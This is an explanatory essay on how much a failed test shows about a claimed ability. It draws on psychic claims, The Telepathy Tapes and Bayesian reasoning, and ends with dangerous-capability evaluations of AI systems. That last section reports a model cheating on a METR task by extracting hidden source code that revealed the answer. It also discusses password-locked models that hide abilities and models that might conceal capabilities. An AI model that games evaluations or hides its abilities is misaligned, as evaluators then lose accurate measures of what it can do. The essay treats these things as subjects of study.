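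None of this shows that she would have succeeded elsewhere, but it could greatly affect d, the chance that someone with the ability passes. Suppose a woman is right about 72% of the patients in her consulting room. If she keeps that rate in front of the cameras, she has a 69% chance of getting at least five out of seven, and a failure counts against her ability by 3.2 to 1. If the strange conditions reduce her rate to 50%, her chance of passing falls to 23%, and a failure counts against her ability by only 1.3 to 1.

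The choice of date matters in the same way. The woman described earlier has an ability that works on 90% of draws on good days, which come one day in three. A wrong card on a day chosen by a television producer counts against her by 1.43 to 1. If she can recognise a good day and picks one for the test, a wrong card counts against her by 10 to 1. An examiner who lets the claimant choose the day therefore gets stronger evidence from a failure, and loses nothing as long as the claimant can't use the choice to cheat.

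Other concessions can raise f along with d. In 2005 Demkina took a test in Tokyo on terms she had partly chosen. She asked that patients bring their latest medical records and that each examination cover only the head, the torso or the limbs. Psi Encyclopedia reports that she diagnosed all seven patients correctly. Its account relies on a newspaper story reposted on her clinic's website and describes nothing that would have stopped her from noticing a patient's limp or age. Her terms may have suited a good observer just as well as someone with a real ability.

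#### The glasses that failed on stage

Sometimes the audience causes the failure. On 17 September 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, demonstrated its new AI glasses at its annual Connect conference. A chef, Jack Mancuso, asked the assistant in his glasses to help him make a steak sauce. The assistant skipped the first steps and responded as if he had already combined the ingredients. He asked again, got the same response, and blamed the Wi-Fi. Later in the show Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, tried several times to answer a video call on another model of the glasses but couldn't.

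Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, gave different reasons on Instagram afterwards. When the chef spoke the command that starts the assistant, it also started on the many other Meta glasses in the building. The company had directed all their traffic to one development server, which became overloaded. This had not happened in rehearsal because fewer glasses were in the room. Bosworth blamed the failed call on a bug the company had never seen before. The display had gone to sleep just as the call arrived, so the option to answer never appeared.

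If Bosworth is right, d for the recipe was high in rehearsal and close to zero in front of an audience. Repeating the request could not help because the server was still overloaded. It would have been a mistake to conclude that the assistant didn't work at all, because some owners of Meta's earlier glasses had been using it for months. The failure on stage therefore needed an explanation of what had gone wrong that evening. Nobody had shown that Demkina could do what she claimed under conditions that ruled out ordinary clues.

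A live demonstration is also a harsh test because the presenter normally gets one attempt at each function. Someone who shows ten functions that each work 95% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one failure.

### Succeeding openly, then blind

An examiner can ask the claimant to check the setting in an open run before the answers are hidden. She uses her ability under the conditions of the real test, with the same examiner, equipment and audience, but she knows the right answers. If she says her ability is working normally, the examiner hides the answers and repeats the procedure. Only her knowledge of the answers has changed, so if she fails the second run, she can't easily blame the lights, the cameras or the examiner's presence.

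An examiner testing the woman with the cards would first show her a few, turn them over, and ask whether she senses them as she does at home. Demkina's examiners could have told her which person in a line had an artificial hip and asked whether she could see it from where she stood. If she had said the picture was unclear, they could have changed the conditions before the test began.

A success in the open run is no evidence that the ability is real, since anyone can name a card they have just seen. The open run is meant to reduce the probability that something is blocking the ability. For the woman whose ability works on 90% of draws unless blocked, a wrong card counted against the ability by only 1.8 to 1 when the chance of a block was 50%. If her assurance reduces that chance to 5%, the same card counts against it by 6.9 to 1.

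The difference grows in a longer test. A block that lasts the whole session limits how strongly a run of failures can count against the ability's existence, just as a bad day does. The limit is 2 to 1 if the chance of a block is 50%, and 20 to 1 if it is 5%.

The claimant might still object that her ability faded between the runs. The examiner can check this by holding another open run at the end. Or the claimant might say that the ability works only when she already knows the answer. In that case she can never learn anything from it, and no blind test could distinguish it from having no ability.

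#### Colours in sealed envelopes

A test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 20 September 2004 came close to this design. The Korean Institute of Brain Science claimed that children trained in its methods could read the colours of cards without their eyes. The statistician William Briggs designed the test for three boys aged 10 to 15 and describes it in *The MIT Dahn Yoga Brain Respiration Experiment*.

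The organisers dealt with many possible complaints in advance. They flew the boys in a week early to get used to the place and the time zone. The institute had received sample envelopes and cards at least three weeks before the test so that the boys could practise. No boy was to take part unless he said he was confident. During the test, the boys could eat sweets, move around, and take as long as they liked over each guess.

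The evening began with a warm-up in which the boys took turns wearing a blindfold and naming the colours of cards they held. They got every card right. Then, without blindfolds, they tried to name the colours of cards in sealed, opaque envelopes. A computer had chosen each card at random from six colours, and nobody in the room knew what the envelopes contained. The institute's staff expected each boy to get about 10 out of 12, because they had reported success rates of 80 to 90% in practice with the same kind of envelope.

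The boys were right 4 times in 19 attempts, when guessing would give about 3. Sung Won Lee, a physician who believed in the training and was running the evening, then stopped the test out of concern about the boys' anxiety. Under the rules, the remaining envelopes counted as misses, but they are not evidence of anything because nobody tried to read them.

As with Demkina, the 19 attempts are stronger evidence against some claims than others. If the attempts are independent, they favour guessing over an 80% success rate by about 3.7 million to 1, over a 50% rate by 26 to 1, and over a 30% rate by only 1.3 to 1. The closing speeches by Lee and the institute's founder included the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. This saying was a poor defence of the success rates the institute had announced, although a much weaker ability could have produced the same score.

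The first of those figures is also far too large for anyone who thinks something might have blocked all three boys that evening. An observer who gives that a 5% chance should treat the failure as evidence against the ability by no more than 20 to 1. The warm-up was important because it made such a block less likely. The boys had just performed perfectly in the same room before the same audience.

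But the warm-up was a different task, in which the boys held the cards, the institute's own trainers had fitted the blindfolds, and everyone else in the room could see the colours. Briggs and two of the other observers suspected that the boys were signalling to one another. After the main test, the oldest boy asked for another blindfold trial and got two more cards right. Then all three boys put on blindfolds at once and the audience kept quiet. Earlier guesses had taken less than a minute. This time two of the boys tried for five to seven minutes, until one complained of a stomach ache and the trial ended without a guess.

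A trial without guesses is weaker evidence than a run of wrong answers, and by then the boys were tired and unhappy. But the contrast suggests that the earlier successes had depended on someone who could see the card. If so, the warm-up had not shown that any unusual ability was working that night. A better open run would have used the envelopes themselves. The trainers could have told each boy the colours in a few sealed envelopes and asked whether he could sense them. The examiners could then have brought out envelopes whose contents nobody in the room knew.

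## Explaining a failure away

A claimant's supporters can usually find a new complaint after a failure, however many the examiner settled in advance. Some even take the failure as a sign that the ability is real.

### Geller without his props

On 1 August 1973 Uri Geller, an Israeli performer who said he could bend spoons with his mind, appeared on Johnny Carson's television programme, *The Tonight Show*. James Randi, a professional magician, had helped Carson prepare and made sure that Geller couldn't handle the spoons and other props before the show. For 22 minutes Geller could not perform. According to a 2014 article in *The New York Times Magazine*, quoted in the blog post *The bad news is that the NYT is still credulously accepting Uri ...* (2023), the failure only made Geller's gifts seem more real to a trusting public, because magic tricks would surely have worked every time.

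This reasoning is partly right. Suppose a real but unreliable power works on half of all evenings, while a conjurer succeeds 99% of the time with his own props and 5% of the time when he can't touch the props beforehand.

| Explanation | Chance of failing on the show | What the failure favours |
|---|---|---|
| Real power that works half the time | 50% | |
| Conjurer with his own props | 1% | The real power, by 50 to 1 |
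| Conjurer denied his own props | 95% | The conjurer, by 1.9 to 1 |

Because Randi had kept the props away from Geller, the right comparison is between an unreliable power and a conjurer without his props. Such a conjurer would be more likely to fail than someone with a real power. The believers instead compared the power with a conjurer who had his own props. The failure does favour the power in that comparison, though 50 to 1 may be too high because a conjurer sometimes misses on purpose to look genuine.

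The calculation should also include Geller's successes elsewhere. With his own props, he would succeed 99% of the time if he were a conjurer and 50% of the time if he had an intermittent ability, so a success favours the conjurer explanation by about 2 to 1. One success with his props and one failure without them together favour it by about 3.8 to 1.

A believer can still reply that the hostile studio suppressed the power. Geller told the Los Angeles Times, in *The Psychic . . . and the Skeptic* (1991), that "negative" situations don't suit his powers, and that this was why he never answered an offer from CSICOP, the sceptics' organisation, to test him. If hostility raises a real power's chance of failing to 95%, the failure is equally likely on both explanations and favours neither. But the believer has then given up the original argument that the failure makes the gifts seem more real.

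The story that the failure made Geller's career is doubtful. Geller is its main source, and he said that an invitation to *The Merv Griffin Show* followed at once. According to the blog post, he had already been on Griffin's show on 19 July, two weeks before he met Carson, so his appearance there on 15 August was not his first. The post reports no sign that his career took off in late 1973. He was certainly famous for part of the 1970s, and Randi called him the "psychic superstar of the century". But by 1991, when lawyers for a watch company he was suing surveyed 105 Americans, only 17 had heard of him.

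### Which assumption to blame

Geller's excuse works because no claim about an ability predicts a test result by itself. "He can bend spoons with his mind" predicts a bent spoon only if we add that he was trying, that he was well, and that nothing in the studio interfered. Philosophers call such additions auxiliary assumptions. When the spoon stays straight, either the claim or one of these assumptions is false, and we can't determine which by logic alone. This is the Duhem–Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

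Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and gave up the assumption that no undiscovered planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where such a planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Gershman (2019), who studies why people hold on to their theories, uses this case to show that an assumption invented to rescue a theory can lead to a discovery.

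Strevens worked out in 2001 how probability theory divides the blame. Let h be the prior probability of the main claim and s the probability of the auxiliary assumption, and suppose for simplicity that neither affects the other. If the two together rule out what happened, and the result matters only because it rules out that combination, the posterior probability of the main claim is

h × (1 − s) / (1 − hs)

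The formula applies to a woman who says she always names the right card unless something blocks her. If she is blocked, or has no ability, she is guessing, so a wrong card is equally likely in both cases. The table compares her with an astronomer who is nearly certain of Newton's laws. Both start 80% sure of the auxiliary assumption.

| | Main claim before | Auxiliary before | Main claim after | Auxiliary after |
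|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can name cards; nothing blocked her | 10% | 80% | 2.2% | 78% |
| Newton's laws hold; no unknown planet | 99% | 80% | 95% | 4% |

A failure counts mostly against whichever assumption was less probable to begin with. The astronomer should therefore conclude that there is an unknown planet, while the woman's examiner should conclude that she has no ability. Both may reason in exactly the same way, but they reach different conclusions because Newton's laws, like the golfer who missed a putt, had a long record of success, and the woman's claimed ability did not.

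Someone might try to avoid this result by choosing a more convenient auxiliary assumption. *An Epistemic Advantage of Drawing on Well-Supported Auxiliary Hypotheses*, an appendix to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic, considers a hypothesis that fits the evidence very badly under the best-supported assumptions and much better under substitutes. The substitutes can help the hypothesis only in proportion to their probability. If there was a 1% chance that the examiner's wristwatch would block the ability, this explanation can preserve only 1% of the claim's initial probability.

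Strevens's formula leaves out the details of Uranus's path, which were also evidence because an undiscovered planet would make Uranus stray in a particular way. The philosopher Deborah Mayo raises a more basic objection in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*. She argues that reconstructing the problem with degrees of belief doesn't settle which hypothesis deserves the blame, and she points out that scientists often do settle it. They usually do so by testing the suspect assumption separately, as astronomers did when they looked for Neptune. The two views are compatible, because an observer can use the formula before anyone has made such a test and then revise s in light of the result.

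Le Verrier later used the same excuse for Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed with Newton's laws. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades and never found it. This time the error was in Newton's laws, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the orbit without a new planet.

### An ability that avoids tests

Believers in "psi", the collective name for effects such as telepathy and moving objects by thought, usually blame failures on something separate from the ability, such as hostility in the studio. The parapsychologist J. E. Kennedy (2003) reviewed evidence for a more radical explanation, that psi itself avoids tests.

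Kennedy describes several patterns in the research:

- **Scores reverse.** At Duke University a teenage boy scored well above chance in informal tests, then significantly below chance when the researchers improved their controls.
- **The effect moves.** For a decade a laboratory at Princeton reported small effects when people tried to influence electronic random number generators. A large replication found no significant effect overall, but the researchers reported other patterns in the data that they took for psi. These patterns differed from the earlier ones, and from one participating laboratory to another.
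- **Effects decline.** After researchers published summaries of seven series of studies, the effects in later studies were on average 90% smaller.
- **Applications collapse.** The physicist Russell Targ and his associates used psychic forecasts to trade silver futures. They were right nine times out of nine, and reportedly made $120,000. They were then right eight times out of nine, and then wrong eight times out of nine.

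Kennedy uses "actively evasive" to mean that something like an intention or a mechanism prevents psi from working reliably. He argues that if psi were merely a weak signal in a lot of noise, results would improve as researchers learned to control the noise, or stay flat if they learned nothing, but would not decline or reverse. He prefers the word "unsustainable" because he thinks psi is sometimes strong and reliable for a while before it becomes evasive.

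Sceptics offer the simpler explanation that the early results came from poor methods and disappeared as the methods improved. Kennedy replies that some effects declined while the methods stayed the same, as in a project to find land mines by extrasensory perception.

This reply leaves out selection. Suppose 100 teams study an effect that doesn't exist, and five get a significant result by luck. Those five are the most likely to continue, and about one in twenty of their new studies will succeed. Their success rate will have fallen sharply even though nobody changed the method and there was no effect to evade them. The silver trades also look less strange when all 27 forecasts are counted together. If each forecast had an even chance of being right, 18 or more would be correct about 6% of the time.

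Selection can't explain everything. Kennedy (2024) notes that the first five experiments in one line of research were all reported as significant, which luck alone would produce about once in three million tries. A sceptic must therefore also suppose that the early researchers made errors in their methods or had too much freedom in analysing their data. Kennedy accepts that exploratory methods inflated the early results, but thinks they also contained some psi. University of Virginia School of Medicine's *Scientists Mine 70 Years of Research in Search of Answers About ESP* (2026) describes a review of brain research on extrasensory perception that found inconsistent methods and a lack of reproducibility in much of the work.

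To explain why psi would avoid researchers, Kennedy considers the possibility that sceptics suppress it with their own psychic influence. If so, psi would work best when a few gifted people tested themselves under a firm rule that nobody else ever learns of a success. Such an experiment could convince only the people who ran it. Kennedy thinks it more likely that some kind of higher consciousness limits psi, perhaps to preserve a sense of mystery and wonder.

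#### Whether this leaves science behind

The parapsychologist Joop Houtkooper objected that Kennedy had placed the cause beyond human control and therefore outside science. Kennedy (2004) answered in *Response to letter on capricious psi* that psi would at worst be outside experimental science. He compared it to the weather, which scientists can model and predict statistically even though nobody can control it.

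The comparison with the weather works as an answer to Houtkooper only if the theory of evasive psi also makes forecasts that could be wrong. Rain falls into a gauge whether or not a meteorologist hopes to measure it, and a forecast of rain is wrong if the day stays dry.

In his 2024 essay, Kennedy suggests that 20% to 35% of confirmatory studies may continue to succeed if psi is real but evasive, while 5% or fewer should succeed if it doesn't exist. By confirmatory studies he means ones that are large enough to detect the effect and whose plans were registered in advance. If ten such studies all failed, the results would favour a success rate of 5% over one of 20% by about 5.6 to 1, and over one of 35% by about 44 to 1. If three of the ten succeeded, the results would favour a rate of 25% over one of 5% by about 24 to 1. Error or fraud might still explain the successes, and Kennedy asks for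 strict precautions against both.

This test is reasonable if psi is an ordinary intermittent ability, with a success rate and a detection probability. But a theory in which psi could fail to appear in every confirmatory study would predict the same results as no psi at all. Kennedy sees a similar problem with the proposal that only people who have meditated intensely for decades can control psi. He warns that it can easily become impossible to refute, because anyone who fails may not be advanced enough.

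### What ten failures leave behind

Before the test, an observer gives the woman with the cards a 10% chance of having a real ability. He splits this between two versions, giving 9% to an ability that works on 30% of draws, including draws under test, and 1% to one that works at home but never under test. He gives the remaining 90% to her having no ability.

A wrong card multiplies the weight of the ordinary version by 0.7, relative to no ability. It doesn't change the weight of the evasive version relative to no ability, because under test a woman with an evasive ability is only guessing. After ten wrong cards the weights are

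- ordinary ability: 9% × 0.7^10 = 0.25%
- evasive ability: 1%
- no ability: 90%

These add up to 91.25%, so the observer divides each by that total to get probabilities.

| Wrong cards in a row | Ordinary ability | Evasive ability | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.28% | 1.10% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 1.10% | 1.1% |

After ten failures, the probability that she has some ability is about 1.4%, and four fifths of that comes from the evasive version. When he considered only the ordinary version, the same failures left a probability of 0.3%. More failures will hardly lower the total, because it can never fall below 1 in 91, or about 1.1%.

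The probability of the evasive version has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, but only because the failures nearly eliminated the ordinary version, which left more probability for the other possibilities. The rise shouldn't comfort her friends, because the odds of an evasive ability against no ability are still 1 to 90, as they were before the first draw.

If she had named the first card correctly instead, the probability of the ordinary version would have risen from 9% to 62%, and that of the evasive version would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. By conservation of expected evidence, a friend who decides that the ability never works under test can't count a pass as support for that view, because a pass would show that the friend was wrong about how the ability works.

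The friend also has to choose the evasive version's share before the draws. If she moves the whole 10% to it after seeing ten wrong cards, she hasn't learned anything from them. Someone who began with 5% on each version would still give the ability a 5.4% chance after ten failures, so testing may never bring people who disagree about the evasive version to agree.

They can still argue about whether 5% was right in the first place. If an ability works at the kitchen table but never under test, it must depend on some difference between the two settings. It might stop when a friend starts writing down the results, when somebody shuffles the deck properly, or when she can no longer see the face of the person holding the card. If it stops exactly when she loses her ordinary clues, an observer who knows nothing else should suspect that she was using them, because that explanation doesn't require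 an ability that is sensitive to being tested.

### The Telepathy Tapes

The same question is central to a current dispute about *The Telepathy Tapes*, a podcast by the filmmaker Ky Dickens that launched in September 2024 and presents some nonspeaking autistic people as telepathic. In a typical demonstration, Dickens shows a random word or number to a child's mother, and the child then spells it out by pointing to letters, often on a board the mother is holding.

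Jonathan Jarry writes in *The Telepathy Tapes Prove We All Want to Believe* (McGill Office for Science and Society) that the podcast gives many reasons why telepathy sometimes fails under test: anxiety, negativity, hatefulness, scepticism and crowds. He also reports that Mia, one of the children, is said to have written in her diary that she can read anybody's mind, but only if they believe in her.

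Excuses that may each sound plausible alone can together imply that telepathy would hardly ever work. Suppose each of the five is present in half of all sessions, independently of the others, and any one is enough to block telepathy. At least one will then be present in 97% of sessions. Yet the podcast reports frequent successes. According to Jarry, Dickens described her own cameraman as a huge sceptic, yet the children succeeded while he was filming. If his scepticism didn't stop them, it is hard to see why another observer's would.

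#### Who is doing the spelling

The critics say the mothers, probably without realising it, show the children which letters to choose. In the videos, Jarry saw Mia's mother hold Mia's jaw or touch her forehead while Mia pointed. Mia failed when her father took her mother's place, although the podcast says she can "see everywhere".

According to The Daily Grail, Dickens took the precaution of renting a house that neither the family nor Diane Hennacy Powell, the psychiatrist whose research inspired the podcast, had been in before. This made it harder for anyone to plant hidden equipment, but it didn't rule out cues from the mother, who knew the answer and was within her daughter's reach.

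Many of the podcast's spelling methods descend from facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing. According to the magazine Asterisk, Howard Shane of Boston Children's Hospital tested it in the early 1990s with a girl named Betsy Wheaton. He showed pictures to Betsy and her helper and asked them to type what they saw. When Betsy saw a cup and the helper saw a hat, she typed "hat", and she also typed what the helper saw for two other mismatched pairs of pictures. Other researchers ran similar tests until 2014 with more than 360 participants, only six of whom showed evidence of writing their own messages. *Evidence or Anecdote?* argues that the podcast's demonstrations support these findings, because the answers followed what the helpers had seen.

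*Rethinking Communication and Consciousness* (Weiler and Woollacott, 2025) suggests that some of these failed tests might have shown faint signs of telepathy. If Betsy could read her helper's mind, she might well have typed "hat". A supporter quoted in *A conversation about cueing with someone involved in the Telepathy Tapes* also complains that the old studies did not allow for telepathy.

Defenders are right that a telepathic child could have given the same answers, but Betsy had seen the cup herself. If a telepathic girl who could spell would type her own picture at least half the time, the chance of getting the helper's word on all three trials is at most 1 in 8. If the helper was choosing the letters, that result is nearly certain. The results therefore favour the explanation that the helper chose the letters by about 8 to 1. A defender can remove this advantage by supposing that the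 helper's thoughts always override what the girl sees. But then her typing can't tell her family what she thinks herself, which is what they most wanted to know, because it only shows what the helper is thinking.

None of this shows that nonspeaking people don't think or understand. Asterisk mentions a participant who gave inconsistent answers through facilitated communication but communicated clearly with picture cards.

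The defenders have a better argument, based on how some people on the podcast type. Weiler and Woollacott count nine who typed on a keyboard or tablet with no physical support, and twelve who pointed to letters on a board without being touched. They also cite eye-tracking research in which nonspeaking people looked at each letter before pointing to it. The supporter adds that a boy named Akhil types too fast to be following his mother's cues.

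These facts count against the idea that somebody is pushing the children's hands. They count much less against visual signals, which a child could also look for before choosing a letter. In the clips, Jarry saw Akhil's mother pointing a finger toward the keyboard and leaning differently from one letter to the next. The clips are also too short to show how many attempts failed. Allen (2026), in *MAHA's treatments for autism*, reports that leading professional organisations don't believe assisted spelling works, while a campaigner wants government agencies to pay for training in it.

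#### Taking the mother out of the room

Both sides want better tests. Jarry would stop showing the mother the answer, since a telepathic child could read it from the journalist's mind. Psi Encyclopedia's *The Telepathy Tapes* describes protocols by the neuroscientist Julia Mossbridge and two colleagues that put the nonspeaking person and the usual communication partner in separate rooms. *Taking the Mindfield Literally*, a summary of their work, reports that several students in early pilot trials successfully described stories that someone was reading elsewhere.

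If nobody near the student knew the story, cueing can't explain a correct description. The strength of the evidence would depend on how many students tried and whether the scorers knew which story was correct. According to Psi Encyclopedia, the team was to present results from formal trials in April 2026. In *Telepathy in Nonspeaking Autism*, Woollacott (2026) described her own talk at a conference that October. The evidence she mentioned was firsthand accounts and case studies.

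Researchers who propose such a trial expect telepathy to work under its conditions. Their claim can now be tested, so a failure would count against it and a success could support it.

### When an excuse is legitimate

People are sometimes right to excuse a failure. Neptune really was pulling on Uranus, and Meta's engineers had good reason to blame an overloaded server for the trouble with their smart glasses.

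An excuse is much more credible if the claimant states it before the test. Mia's family, for example, could have said from the start that she could read only her mother's mind. Someone who looks for an excuse afterwards can search through everything that happened that day and will nearly always find one. A late excuse may still be true, but the observer should give it the probability it had before the failure, which is hard to judge honestly once the failure has made the excuse convenient.

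A good excuse also has consequences that people can check without assuming the ability is real. Le Verrier's planet, for example, had to be in a certain part of the sky. Researchers can check the claim that sceptics suppress psychic effects by comparing believing and sceptical experimenters who follow the same procedure. Jarry describes a study that came close to this. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem had reported that people could guess which of two curtains a computer would later put a picture behind with 53% accuracy, where chance would give 50%. Thirty scientists, half of them believers in his findings and half sceptics, repeated the experiment with about 20 times as many participants. The overall result was 49.89%. If sceptical experimenters had merely blocked the effect, the believers' share of the data should still have lifted the total above 50%.

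Finally, the excuse has to apply to successes as well as failures. A claimant who blames bright lights for a wrong card has to explain any right cards she named under the same lights. Likewise, an examiner who dismisses a success because the deck was badly shuffled can't count a failure with the same deck against her.

### Repeating a bad test

Suppose a man wakes at night convinced that there is an intruder in his house. He searches and finds nobody, and the same happens the next night. An intruder who escapes every search seems less plausible each time, and after enough searches the man might reasonably conclude that nobody is there.

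But suppose the man has a cousin who claims to be psychic, and he watches 1,000 demonstrations from the same chair without ever catching his cousin cheating. If the trick can't be seen from that chair, he learns no more from the thousandth demonstration than from the first. Yet the same reasoning would lead him to believe that his cousin is psychic, because a trick that escapes detection 1,000 times would seem very implausible.

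The searches for the intruder can fail in the same way. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding an intruder if the method works, but there is a 10% chance that the method is useless, perhaps because the searcher never looks in the attic. Ten empty searches then count against there being an intruder by about 9.9 to 1. A thousand count by only 10 to 1, because they all share the same possible flaw. If the searcher uses a different method each night, and each has its own separate 10% chance of being useless, ten empty searches count by almost 400 to 1. An examiner who has failed to find an ability ten times in the same way should therefore change the test before running it again.

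#### The experimenter's regress

This advice assumes that people can tell a good test from a bad one. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in the 1980s that they often can't when the existence of the thing being tested for is in dispute. He had studied the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, but other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Their detectors might have been bad, or there might have been no waves strong enough to detect. The physicists needed to know the right result to judge whether a detector was good, but they needed a good detector to find out the right result. Collins called this circle the "experimenter's regress", and he thought that scientists escape it through social negotiation, since the experiments alone can't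 settle the matter.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had better reasons than that. They fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and showed that they could detect them, more reliably with their own method of analysis than with Weber's. Weber objected that real waves might look different from the pulses. Some of the critics then tried his method on their own data and still found nothing. Weber had also reported signals that reached his detector and another laboratory's at the same moment, but the two sets of recordings turned out to be about four hours apart.

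Collins could answer that calibration works only if the artificial pulses are enough like real waves. Physicists could assume this fairly safely because they had a theory of what a gravitational wave would do to a metal bar. Nobody has a comparable theory of telepathy, so an examiner can check that his procedure would record a correct answer, but not that telepathy would work in his room. An open run before the blind one helps, because the claimant then says whether the room seems right.

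The two sides can also agree on what counts as a good test before anyone knows the result. The scientists who repeated Bem's experiment consulted him and other experts about the design, and he approved the changes they made. A believer who accepts a procedure in advance will find it hard to argue later that it could never have detected the ability. The believer may honestly discover a flaw afterwards, but should then be able to say what it is and help design a test without it.

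## Why an AI system can fail a test for a capability it has

Researchers can test AI systems in ways they cannot test psychics. They can repeat a test thousands of times, change one condition while holding the rest fixed, and read a full record of what the system did. Even so, a system sometimes fails at something it can do, then succeeds once somebody rewrites the instructions, replaces the software around the system, or corrects the scoring.

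A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a language model's dangerous capability as its ability to move an attacker along the steps from model access to a harmful outcome.

These abilities are nearly always intermittent because language models write partly at random. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, normally drawing each one from a weighted list of candidates. Two runs from the same instructions can therefore diverge after a few words, and one may succeed where the other fails.

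### One run, step by step

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a company's network. They build a simulated network and put a secret file on a protected server. They write a prompt telling the model to find the file, and connect the model to a command line through a "scaffold", a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. They set the number of attempts and the number of tokens the model may use on each. An attempt succeeds if the model submits the contents of the file. Testers use the prompts, tools, training, attempts and computing budget to draw out what the model can do, and call them "elicitation".

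A capable model can fail at any of these steps. Guidelines for evaluators from METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, list dozens of ways this can happen.

The task itself may be broken. If the server with the secret file has crashed, no model can reach it, so the failure is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. METR also warns of instructions that have two reasonable readings when only one earns credit, and of online services that let people in but block automated visitors. Some faults affect many runs at once. If the testers' computers are overloaded for an afternoon, every run that afternoon may fail, and fifty such failures provide no more evidence than one.

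A model can fail a hacking test for reasons unrelated to its hacking ability. A bug may cut off the end of the instructions. The model may do half the work and suggest that someone else finish, or say that a language model can't use the internet when it has a working connection. It may also refuse because the request looks harmful. A refusal masks an ability without removing it, as Sally's aunt did with her singing. METR expects that a little more training would remove most refusals.

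Sometimes a filter installed by the company that runs a model blocks an exchange before the model can refuse. Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological questions and found that filters silently dropped up to 78.6% of exchanges. Scoring those exchanges as a lack of knowledge would have badly underestimated what the models knew. Jin and colleagues therefore measured each model's knowledge separately from its resistance to pressure. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in how well they resisted, and the most resistant ones did not give less useful answers when they did comply.

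When a model needs tools to pass a test, its success depends on whether they work, just as Marvin's memory for cards depended on his song. A model may be capable of attacking the server but fail because its browser doesn't display the page with the flaw.

The number of attempts matters because chance affects the result of each one. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark whose creators ran every test three times from different random starting points, and reports that only 80% of individual tests gave the same verdict all three times. The models' overall scores hardly changed because luck averages out over many tasks, but testers who care about one dangerous task don't benefit from that averaging.

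A model can also fail a test because it runs out of budget. An agent that checks every step for mistakes may use up its tokens before it reaches the server. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs, when they had more computing power and data.

Finally, the scoring may be wrong. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scoring code disqualified some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

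Other scoring decisions are a matter of judgement. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. R&D World reports that the time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

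A model that steals the answer hasn't shown whether it can do the task, because it never needed to do it as intended. In a hacking evaluation, the theft may itself be the capability the testers were looking for. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

#### Which failures to forgive

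METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. "Spurious" failures, such as refusals, crashes and cut-off instructions, have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Evaluators should fix them and run the task again, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce these on a separate set of practice tasks, then accept any that remain in the actual test. "Tradeoffs" are failures that may cause trouble on other tasks if fixed. For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks its work too much, but less checking would produce more mistakes on other tasks.

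The guidelines are reasonable, but METR described them as informed guesses and had not confirmed experimentally that the categories behave as expected. Discounting failures also raises the score, so an evaluator has to check just as carefully for successes that don't reflect the capability, such as a solution memorised from training data.

METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which someone has trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Testers know that this model has the ability, so they can measure how often their elicitation recovers it. Nobody can do this for card-naming, because there is no known case of the ability. A model that hides an ability without anyone intending it to is a harder problem, discussed in "What a null result on a dangerous capability can justify".

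### Presence and absence

The argument over failed tests of language models began in earnest in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Earlier that year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published a list of foolish answers from its predecessor, GPT-2, as evidence that the model had no common sense. GPT-3 handled the same questions well when users tried them, but critics soon found others that it got wrong. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He thought that many published failures came from badly written prompts, and that what mattered was whether any prompt would work.

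Each camp accused the other of selecting examples. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion from that period, opens with the worry that enthusiasts kept retrying until they got a good answer and then shared only that one. A reply argues that bad prompting distorts the picture far more than selection does. Selection might make an answer that appears once in 100 tries look typical, but a bad prompt can almost eliminate an answer the model would otherwise give nearly every time.

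The reply's example is temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so it gives the same answer every time. That answer can be wrong even if the model would nearly always find the right one when someone let it generate several answers and ranked them. A thousand failures at temperature zero therefore count as only one, just as ten wrong cards on one of the woman's off days did.

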